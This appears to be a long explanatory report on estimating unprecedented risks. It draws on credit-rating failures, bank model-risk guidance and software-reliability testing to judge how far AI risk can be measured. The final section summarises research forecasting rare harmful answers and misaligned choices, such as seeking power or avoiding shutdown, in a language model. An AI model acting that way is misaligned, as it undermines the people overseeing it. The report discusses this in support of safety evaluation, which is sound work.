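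The same arithmetic applies to safeguards around an AI system. If a harmful act has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of such acts, a developer can claim a 0.1% chance of failure only if the misses are independent. If all three miss the same acts because one trick defeats them all, the chance is 10%.

### What the fees changed

The issuers of securities, not the investors who relied on the ratings, paid the agencies. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating securities backed by pooled debts and 32% from rating corporate bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's view could take its next deal to another, and Witt says issuers almost always chose the highest rating they could get.

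Banks also complained about individual analysts. In late 2004 or early 2005, someone who built CDOs at Goldman Sachs asked Witt to keep Richard Michalek, a lawyer who checked CDO contracts for Moody's, off the bank's deals for a year. Witt agreed because he feared that a complaint to senior managers would get Michalek fired. Michalek recalls in *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010) that the head of the division had already summoned him over banks' complaints about his many comments and asked why he should not be fired. Michalek then cut back his comments. In 2002 or 2003 he compared his own deals with those of a colleague known for cursory reviews, and found the ratings on the colleague's deals had held up markedly worse. He could not say whether the difference came from his reviews, luck, or banks steering their most aggressive deals to the colleague.

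This testimony is good evidence of pressure, but most of it concerns contracts and staffing rather than default probabilities. Witt never felt that the group was getting ratings wrong, but did think Moody's spent far too little on making them accurate. Transaction volume was growing by 50% a year, and the group had no research staff of its own. Witt's boss refused to pay an extra $20,000 to hire a strong statistician, who went to an insurance company instead.

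The Department of Justice found documents that link competition more directly to the rating standards. In March 2004, a month before a committee loosened the Aaa target, an internal memo warned that Moody's might be unable to compete for one type of CDO under the existing standard. The committee also had a technical argument, so the documents show mixed motives. In February 2005, managers noted that new correlations had "made us more competitive". Moody's had tested the new correlations and risk models on two CDOs built from mortgage bonds, and both had lower expected losses than under the old method. But in Witt's own earlier comparison, on a different pool, the new method was slightly stricter at the Aaa level. The 2005 change therefore seems to have loosened standards for some CDOs but not others.

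In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) used one large rating agency's records on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 to measure how analysts departed from their risk model. They compared the share of each CDO that the model would have allowed to be rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. On average, the actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

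Griffin and Tang found that analysts' adjustments to the risk model's output were not explained by strengths the model can miss, such as the manager's experience, insurance and other protections, even though analysts are supposed to use judgment about such things. The CDOs with the worst model results received the largest adjustments. In the bottom fifth, an average of 42.6% qualified as AAA under the model, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, 85.3% was AAA and the adjustment was close to zero. By July 2009 the CDOs with larger adjustments had been downgraded more, so the analysts would have done better to use the model's output unadjusted.

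Griffin and Tang also found that, until April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA slices met only the agency's default standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its risk model and its AAA standard, it would have rated its AAA notes BBB on average. This shows that the analysts were not simply passing on the output of a faulty formula, though it doesn't explain why they made the adjustments.

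Economists have proposed two ways competition could have inflated ratings. With "rating shopping", every agency rates honestly, but the issuer publishes only the most favorable rating. With "rating catering", an agency inflates its own rating to keep the business. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, find that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which is what shopping would produce. But more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, so they doubt that shopping caused most of the damage. They put more blame on statistical models that ignored economy-wide causes of default.

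*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) reaches a different result with 2,790 CDOs. AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), were more likely to default than those with a rating from only one of them. The results may differ partly because Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades only up to January 2008, before most had happened, and studied a broader mix of securities.

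For 724 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. The default probabilities differed by 30% on average and the default correlations by 58%, yet the AAA slices were typically identical because the agencies adjusted their models' results. When Moody's assumptions allowed a 10% larger AAA slice than S&P's did, S&P added about 4% to the size its own model gave. When the downgrades came, the agency that had started with more pessimistic assumptions tended to cut its rating further. That agency therefore seems more likely to have set its doubts aside to win the deal than to have treated its rival's optimism as evidence.

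Griffin and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that incentives affected the ratings themselves. An investor who saw two AAA ratings might have taken the second as confirmation of the first, even though one agency had partly matched its rating to the other's. Outside evaluators of AI systems will face a similar problem if developers can choose among them.

### A rating that could have been checked

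The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) is a useful contrast because it had no tranches and did not depend on mortgage records. A fund took investors' cash and sold insurance against defaults by large companies, covering up to fifteen times as much debt as it had cash. If the price of that insurance rose, the fund lost money because it had already sold insurance at the lower price. At fifteen times leverage, a rise of $10 a year for each $10,000 insured would cost the fund roughly 7% of its cash. After a loss, the fund sold more insurance, within a fixed limit, to win the money back. This worked if prices soon returned to normal. If the fund's value fell to about a tenth of the original investment, it closed and the investors took the loss.

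In March 2007 Moody's gave an Aaa rating to a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) from the Swiss bank UBS that insured only the debt of financial firms. Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, calculate that this rating implied a less than 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year. The CPDO defaulted that November.

Gordy and Willemann tested the agencies' assumptions about insurance prices against actual prices for companies in different rating grades. The table gives the yearly cost of insuring $10,000 of debt, in dollars.

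| Companies rated | October 2002 | March 2007 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 49 | 11 | 63 |
| A | 99 | 20 | 54 |
| Baa | 236 | 43 | 75 |

Prices on the day of the UBS default were high compared with the previous spring but not with 2002, when prices for A and Baa companies had been much higher. Yet under Moody's assumptions, the chance that the A price would reach its November level within eight months was about 1 in 4,000. In 20 million simulations, the three prices never reached their November levels together. Starting from $32 for a broad index in March 2007, S&P's risk model never produced a price above $102 within a year in 10 million simulations, but the actual price reached $145 in eleven months.

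One cause was that Moody's assumed too low a correlation between price movements for A and Baa companies. It assumed about 8%, while Gordy and Willemann measured 39% in 2001–2003 and 66% from 2004 to mid-2007. Most of that evidence was available when Moody's rated the UBS notes. The indices that CPDOs insured had begun trading only in 2003 and 2004, so their history covered just a few calm years, but prices for individual companies went back further and included a bad year.

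The older data would not have predicted everything that happened. The UBS fund was concentrated in financial firms, including mortgage and bond insurers, whose prices rose far more than the market's. Gordy and Willemann reconstructed a CPDO based on the broad indices, and it survived until November 2008, by which time prices had passed their 2002 levels. Still, a check against 2002 prices would have shown that the risk model gave ordinary bad years almost no probability, which was reason enough to withhold an Aaa rating.

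Two other agencies, neither of which had rated the first CPDOs, questioned the AAA ratings at the time. DBRS, a smaller firm, reported in April 2007 that reasonable assumptions could support AAA but could equally support BBB. Fitch concluded that the deals did not deserve even AA.

Moody's also had a programming error. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2010), found that the error had raised the results for eleven CPDO issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. An analyst discovered it in January 2007 and Moody's fixed the code in February, but in April a committee declined to lower the existing ratings, partly to protect the company's reputation. The error can't explain the UBS rating, which came after the fix. According to press reports cited by Gordy and Willemann, Moody's made two other changes at the same time that offset the correction. When Gordy and Willemann reversed the likely changes,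 they still found almost no chance of the prices that followed.

The rating of another CPDO led to legal liability in Australia. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) describes a unanimous ruling that S&P had breached its duty of care and misled investors, including twelve local councils, by rating such notes AAA.

### How far the agencies' defence goes

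S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. That is largely true of the fall in house prices. Investors with their own money at stake missed it too. The premium they demanded over the benchmark interest rate on Aaa CDO notes fell from over 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005. Witt adds that Moody's published its method, so a sceptical investor could have objected.

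Witt is right that the record did not support much higher correlations, but with so few defaults it could not support low ones either. This lack of data made commercial pressure harder to resist, because in practice the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to be stricter. Witt says that managers could lose business to a more lenient rival as long as they could explain why Moody's was right, and that past data were almost the only argument nobody could attack. When Moody's tightened its ratings of commercial mortgage securities at the start of the crisis, Witt recalls, its market share fell from about 75% to 25%. The analyst who pressed for that change could point to trouble already visible in the markets, while an analyst worried about house prices in 2005 had no comparable evidence.

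The defence that the slump was hard to foresee is weaker for choices that did not depend on foreseeing it. Moody's knew it was using an unpublished Aaa target, and the analysts in Griffin and Tang's sample knew what their own risk model had produced. The CPDO ratings failed when tested against prices already on record.

Fees alone do not make ratings unreliable. Companies also pay for ratings of their own bonds, yet Gordy and Willemann note that no corporate bond rated Aaa had defaulted within two years since at least 1920. A few banks that repeatedly brought CDO deals to an agency probably had more leverage over it than a company that seldom borrows. Still, corporate ratings were based on decades of default records and did not depend on how often bonds default together.

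Removing the upward adjustments would not have saved most of the Aaa CDO notes either. Cordell and colleagues estimated that the CDOs as a group lost two-thirds of their value. In a CDO with losses that large, only a senior slice of about a third or less escapes. Even for the riskiest-looking fifth of CDOs in Griffin and Tang's study, the unadjusted model supported an Aaa slice of 42.6%. The two samples do not match exactly, and individual CDOs varied a lot around the average, but these figures suggest that stricter use of the same risk model would have reduced the losses without preventing them.

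The best explanation is probably that wrong assumptions about shared risk caused most of the losses, that slicing the debt twice made those errors far more destructive, and that the fees discouraged people from correcting them. Nobody can measure how much each factor contributed, because no agency rated the same CDOs without being paid by the issuers. An agency not paid by issuers would still have had to estimate how mortgage bonds behave in a national slump, with no recent slump to draw on. It could at least have tested its risk model against the worst years for which anyone had data, a test that the CPDO ratings would have failed.

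## What do bank standards require of a risk model, and how much of it needs past outcomes?

Banks use risk models to approve loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold. The main American standard for checking those models was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve labeled SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

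Neither text could have corrected the CDO ratings, because SR 11-7 came out after the crisis and both texts apply to banks, not rating agencies. They are still useful for judging estimates of AI risk because they set out in detail what a risk model needs before anyone relies on it. Only some of those requirements depend on a record of past outcomes.

### What changed in 2026

Much of the structure stayed the same. In both texts, validation (checking that a model works as intended) has three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Both also cover effective challenge, errors that several models share, and models bought from outside.

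The agencies cut most of the detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the removed passages, including those on early-warning measures, code checks, and the study of cases in which staff overrule a model.

The definition of a model also became narrower. SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that produced numerical estimates, even if all its inputs were expert judgments. SR 26-2 covers only "complex" methods and leaves out simple arithmetic. A bank that used a rule like Moody's rule for mortgage tranches below Aaa could now argue that the rule is not a model.

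The biggest change is the agencies' statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it. The cover letter to the old text, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied the standard "as appropriate" to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised.

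SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover other AI models, such as those that score loan applications. The agencies said in the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they would "in the near future" ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects opinions and imposes no rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

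In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even if the technology is simple. A basic agent that can start payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated system that only drafts internal documents.

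The exclusion applies to AI systems that banks use. A developer's method for estimating how dangerous an AI system is would still count as a model under the broader 2011 definition. The reasoning behind the bank standards can apply to that method whatever the agencies decide about AI systems.

### Requirements that need outcomes

Outcomes analysis compares a risk model's estimates with what later happened. The best-known form is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period whose data weren't used to build the model. Suppose a model gives a trading desk a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million on any day. In a year of 250 trading days, a loss that large should happen two or three times. If it happens ten times, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a correct model would produce ten or more such losses in fewer than one year in 3,000. That figure assumes the losses are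 independent, so under SR 11-7 the bank should also check whether they cluster.

The test works because the desk produces a new outcome every day. A rating that covers five years would need 1,250 years to produce 250 separate periods. Rating hundreds of CDOs at once doesn't shorten the wait much if one slump can ruin them all.

For models with long horizons, the 2011 text recommends "early warning" measures that start soon after a model's first use. For instance, a mortgage lender could count borrowers who miss one of their first few payments. These measures still depend on outcomes, though milder and more frequent ones, and they help only if those outcomes have the same causes as the severe ones.

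Ongoing monitoring depends partly on outcomes, because a bank needs them to tell whether a model is becoming less accurate. The bank must also watch for changes in products, customers and markets that could make the model unsuitable, which it can do without outcomes. SR 11-7 gives the example of a credit model that does not keep up with changes in lending standards, leading the bank to make costly decisions before the model's performance visibly worsens.

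Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with real results, is hardest to apply to expert judgment, because analysts rely on experts mostly where data are scarce. Yet the agencies recommend it even when experts supplied much of a model's design. SR 26-2 says it "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment," and SR 11-7 contained nearly the same sentence. This is good advice for a bank whose loan officers adjust credit scores, because the bank soon learns which borrowers default. But for a risk with no record, there are no results to compare with the experts' estimates.

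A record that covers only good years can also make sound judgment look wrong. Roger Stein's team at Moody's raised its risk model's predicted losses to match the views of mortgage specialists. In a back-test on loans from the early 2000s, the model would probably have looked less accurate with that change than without it.

Neither text makes outcomes the only test of expert judgment. Under SR 11-7, reviewers should also examine the logic and information behind the judgment and check that the experts worked systematically. This review can expose careless or contradictory guesses, but it can't show that a guess is right.

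### Requirements that do not

To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine a model's design, assumptions and data. They ask why the developers chose a particular formula and whether the data resemble the cases the model will be used for. Under SR 11-7, developers who substitute one product's record for another's should say so and justify it. Reviewers should also vary the inputs slightly, separately and together, to see how much the result changes, and then try extreme values. SR 26-2 reduces this testing to a brief mention of comparing alternative assumptions and methods. Reviewers can make all these checks without any past failures, but the checks can't show which input is correct.

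Effective challenge is criticism by people who are competent, independent and able to get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies suggested separating reviewers from developers, linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews and giving them explicit authority to object. A history of models being changed because a reviewer objected is one sign that the arrangement works. The agencies also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

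SR 26-2 still mentions expertise, independence and influence, but the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable, since a separate department can approve everything it sees. But an outsider can check an organisation chart far more easily than the rigor of a review.

The passage on aggregate risk hardly changed. A bank should look for assumptions, data or methods that several of its models share, because one mistake could make all of them wrong. In practice, the bank needs an inventory of its models that records where each one gets its inputs, including those that are other models' outputs.

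Purchased models are harder to check because sellers often keep their code and data secret. Under SR 11-7, a bank should ask the seller for test results and known limitations. If the bank can't see inside the model, it can still vary the inputs and compare the results with another model's. It should then track how well the model performs on the bank's own business, which requires outcome data. SR 26-2 has a shorter version of these checks.

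The two texts differ most on using a model before validation is complete. Under SR 11-7, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should stop using the model or permit it only under "very tight constraints" until they are fixed. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. If "data paucity" makes validation impossible before first use, the bank should tell users and senior managers, and add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty.

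SR 26-2 has no equivalent of the advice on barring or rejecting a model. It lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if, for example, the bank has "an urgent business need", provided that it warns the people affected and considers limits or closer monitoring. This works for a delay of a few months but poorly for a risk with no past outcomes, because the validation that depends on them may never be complete.

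### Would the standards have exposed the CDO ratings?

The table gives a likely result for each requirement if the rating agencies had voluntarily followed SR 11-7 in 2005 and banks had applied it to the CDO notes they bought.

| Requirement | Needs observed outcomes? | Would it have exposed the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | No | Yes: guessed correlations and unstable results |
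| Outcomes analysis | Yes | Probably not before 2007 |
| Ongoing monitoring | Partly | Partly: weaker loans and less varied pools |
| Effective challenge | No | Yes, if the critics could block a rating |
| Aggregate risk | No | Yes: shared dependence on house prices |
| Checks on bought-in models | Partly | Yes, for a bank that read the published method |
| Limits on use before validation | No | Yes under SR 11-7, doubtful under SR 26-2 |

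A reviewer could have tested Witt's ten-bond example with a pocket calculator. Doubling the default probability increases the senior investors' risk of loss from 0.10% to 1.3%. Raising the default correlation from 9% to 13% instead, which reduces the ten bonds to seven, increases the risk to 0.38%. Making both changes increases it to 2.6%, about half the risk Moody's had assumed for a single BBB bond. Nobody in 2005 could have confirmed the larger inputs or ruled them out.

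Moody's added margins for error, but SR 11-7 warns that choosing an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be cautious if the distribution itself is wrong. Stein's team multiplied the losses in its worst simulated economy, but the simulations did not produce large enough extreme losses.

Outcomes analysis might have made matters worse. Mortgage securities had rarely defaulted, so a back-test would have revealed few problems. CDO managers were already learning from outcomes when they moved into mortgage bonds after the losses of 2001 and 2002.

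Monitoring the pools themselves would have been more useful. Subprime lending was growing fast, while borrowers' credit quality and the average diversity score were falling. Anyone could have seen these changes before the losses, though not how much they mattered.

An inventory of risk models would have shown that Moody's used its mortgage-bond ratings as inputs to its CDO ratings, and that both depended on house prices not falling nationwide. The inventory would not have given the probability of such a fall, but a committee that saw that thousands of Aaa ratings depended on one untested assumption would have had good reason to ask what would happen if it was wrong.

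Effective challenge depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Witt's defence was that critics could not have justified much higher correlations in 2005. Under SR 11-7, however, developers should be able to demonstrate that their data suit the model. A reviewer would have had to show only that Moody's could not support its 14% correlation for two subprime bonds, not that the figure was too low. The reviewer would also have needed the power to delay a rating. Michalek persistently criticised CDO contracts and nearly lost his job over his comments.

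Two checks that bank regulators dropped or shortened in 2026 would have caught the upward adjustments. Under SR 11-7, banks should record how often people overrule a model and why. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, 84% of the adjustments went upward, which an internal reviewer could have spotted without waiting for a default. SR 11-7 also calls for benchmarking, which means comparing a model's inputs and outputs with another model's. Two rating agencies' AAA slices were typically identical even though their correlation assumptions differed by 58% on average, so a reviewer would have had to compare the assumptions as well as the ratings to see the disagreement.

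Banks that bought CDO notes were in some ways better placed than the rating agencies to apply the standard, because they did not depend on issuers' fees. SR 11-7 covers vendors' data, parameter values and complete models, so it could reasonably extend to a rating that a bank uses to measure risk. A bank that asked how Moody's had chosen its correlations would have found Gluck and Remeza's published admission that reliable default data did not exist, but not the looser Aaa target, which was unpublished.

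By disclosing the problem, Moody's had therefore already done part of what SR 11-7 requires when data are missing. But it did not add matching controls, such as a limit on the number of CDOs it would rate Aaa or a refusal to give that rating to a pool of middle tranches. Under SR 26-2, a manager could have cited urgent business need, which would have sounded reasonable with transactions growing by 50% a year.

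This exercise is an easy test for the standard, because the agencies wrote SR 11-7 after the financial crisis and the CDO ratings are close to being the data used to build it. In the same text, they caution banks that a model's good fit to the data used to build it is no substitute for back-testing. Even if the standard deals well with the last failure, it may miss one with a different cause.

### Fast-changing systems and voluntary rules

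SR 11-7 works best for a model that stays the same between reviews. The agencies recommended a review at least once a year and a new validation after any material change. A generative AI system can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may update it without the bank's involvement. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC lists a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI.

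*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, criticizes SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in the same publication, replies that the agencies left AI out because it changes too quickly for any fixed framework, not necessarily because it needs no governance. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell note that the excluded systems are still subject to the general expectations for how banks manage risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

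The OCC's November framework is a partial answer. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how fast a system changes and how much its answers vary. They may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. These measures are sensible, but a bank can't learn the probability of a rare event in advance by monitoring for it.

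Rapid change weakens outcomes analysis the most, because reviewers may learn little about a new version from the record of an old one. Outcomes analysis was already the hardest requirement to meet for an unprecedented risk. Reviewers can still re-examine the design, the shared assumptions and the reasons for a judgment with each version, if they have the time.

The other dispute is whether voluntary guidance changes what banks do. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not law, yet Orrick reports that it drove substantial spending on regular validation, documentation and organisational structures. Banks complained that examiners treated it as more prescriptive than the agencies intended. The OCC (2025) promised to emphasise flexibility to community bank examiners. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) supported the principles but objected that supervisors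 applied them inconsistently and so made it harder for banks to adopt AI.

So voluntary guidance did change conduct, probably in large part because examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it. The agencies have now given up most of that leverage. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that, because of the growing risks from AI, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. But the reply in American Banker credits SR 26-2 with recognising that not using models is risky too. SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, so it is too early to tell whether banks are validating their models less carefully.

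If a bank stops back-testing its trading models, it may discover the mistake from its daily losses within months. But if it stops questioning the assumptions behind a rare-event model, it may see no ill effects for years, while it saves money and approves deals faster. So when nobody requires them, the checks that matter most for unprecedented risks are the easiest for a bank to neglect.

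## What can testing show about a failure that has never been seen?

An AI developer with no past failures to learn from can still run tests, often millions of them. A long series of tests without a failure gives some evidence about the risk, but how much depends on the number of tests, what the developer believed beforehand, and whether the AI system behaves in tests as it does in real use.

### The limit from zero failures

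Suppose an AI system fails each task with the same probability p, and that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n clean results can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the highest failure rate the tests don't rule out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. After 300 clean tests it is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests in total if one fails. For an AI system that handles a billion requests a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean about a thousand failures a day.

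The limit covers only failures that the tester notices. If the grading misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer who runs 300 scenarios 10,000 times each has three million results, but the repeats add nothing if the system gives the same result every time it runs a scenario. The limit on the share of scenarios it fails is then 3/300, or 1%, rather than one in a million.

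### Laplace's rule and the starting belief

A system that never fails and one that fails at a rate of 1/n can both produce n clean tests, so an upper limit on the failure rate is not an estimate of it. In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived an estimate by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing. He found that after n clean tests, the chance of failure on the next one is 1/(n + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record and taking the share of failures. After 10 clean tests the rule gives 8.3%, while the upper limit is 26%. After 1,000 the figures are 0.1% and 0.3%.

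Other people could reasonably start from other imaginary records. The table compares three.

| Imaginary record | Before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2 cases (Laplace) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 1,000,002 |
| 1 failure in 1,000 cases | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,001,000 |
| 0.01 failures in 1 case | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 100,100 | 1 in 100,000,100 |

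After 10 tests, the first two estimates are still 84 times apart, so they mostly reflect starting beliefs. After a million clean tests, they nearly agree. But the third stays about a hundred times below Laplace's however many clean tests follow. Its starting assumption of a hundredth of a failure reflects a belief that a system almost certainly either has a given flaw or lacks it, and probably lacks it. Clean tests alone can't settle the disagreement between this belief and Laplace's.

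Under Laplace's assumption, the chance of no failure in the next m uses after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean tests, this gives about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses and a 99.9% chance of at least one in the next million.

### The limit that software engineers reached

Engineers met this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge can expect only an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. Such an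 observer would need to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of operation without failure to put the median time to failure at a billion hours.

A stronger starting belief shortens the test only by replacing some of the test evidence with assumption. The simplest version of the formula treats the observer's starting belief as some number of imaginary failure-free hours and adds them to the real ones. To claim a median time to failure of 1,000,000 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the observer has to start with a belief worth 999,000 hours.

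In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take over a million years to appear on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that failure rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

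Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to be confident that it hadn't except another long run without failures. An AI developer who retrains a system after a failure faces the same problem, except to the extent that results from one AI system predict results from the next.

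AI developers do have a large advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli conceded that testing could work for a system that has few inputs and can be run much faster than real time. With 10,000 copies, three million hour-long tasks would take less than two weeks. So a developer can plausibly test for a one-in-a-million failure on short tasks. This is much less plausible for projects that take an agent weeks, and someone or something still has to judge whether each result was acceptable.

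### Claiming no more than one can defend

Later work in software reliability tried to reduce what an assessor has to assume. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes one such method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, considers every complete starting belief consistent with them, updates each one on the test results, and reports the least favorable answer.

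Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, specifies nothing else about its failure rate, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the least favorable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After 1,000 tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 91%, and after 3,000 it is at least 98%. But if the assessor wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence stays at 80% however many tests the system passes, because the remaining 20% could lie just above that rate. The method therefore helps distinguish claims the tests support from those that rest only on the assessor's initial judgment.

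Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, whose software and surroundings change faster than anyone can collect new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts 80% confident, and 200 clean runs in the new area raise that to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old area raises it to about 89.9%. More old runs hardly help, because the limit depends on the starting beliefs and on how the two areas compare.

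*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a system in stages and uses each stage's clean record to justify the next. This limits the number of people exposed while confidence is low. The approach suits frequent, moderate harms better than a catastrophe that could happen in the first stage.

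### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how likely each request was to get a harmful answer. AI systems vary their answers, so of two requests that a system refused, one might get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test.

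For each request, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measure an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They either calculate it from the probabilities that the AI system assigns to the words of a chosen answer, or sample hundreds of answers and count how many show the behaviour. Much of the risk in a large release comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to predict how high these will be among many more requests than were tested.

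Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The tenfold increase from 100 requests to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. The tester therefore expects some request to elicit the failure about once in 60 tries, even though no request in the test does so more than once in several thousand.

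In symbols, if one request in n has an elicitation probability above p, then

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the test. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the formula holds, the points lie on a straight line, which the tester extends.

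Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum tends towards one of three families of curves as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this kind of plot. They support this assumption by analogy with the way AI systems' errors shrink during training, and by how well it fits, but neither proves that it holds for a new behaviour.

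To check the forecasts, the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the results of simulated releases of up to 90,000. For attempts to get harmful information, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Overestimating the risk is the safer error here. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least three and a half orders of magnitude. With 900 test requests and a release of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

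Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. They forecast how often the instructions would make it prefer the misaligned answer, using only tests in which it had never preferred that answer. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. An alternative method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

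Both methods used the same clean tests, and Jones and colleagues could tell which was better only because they had also run the larger set. Their forecasts extend up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones requires six. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but nobody has checked it that far out. Moody's also chose a curve for a region without data when it used the normal copula, which has thin tails.

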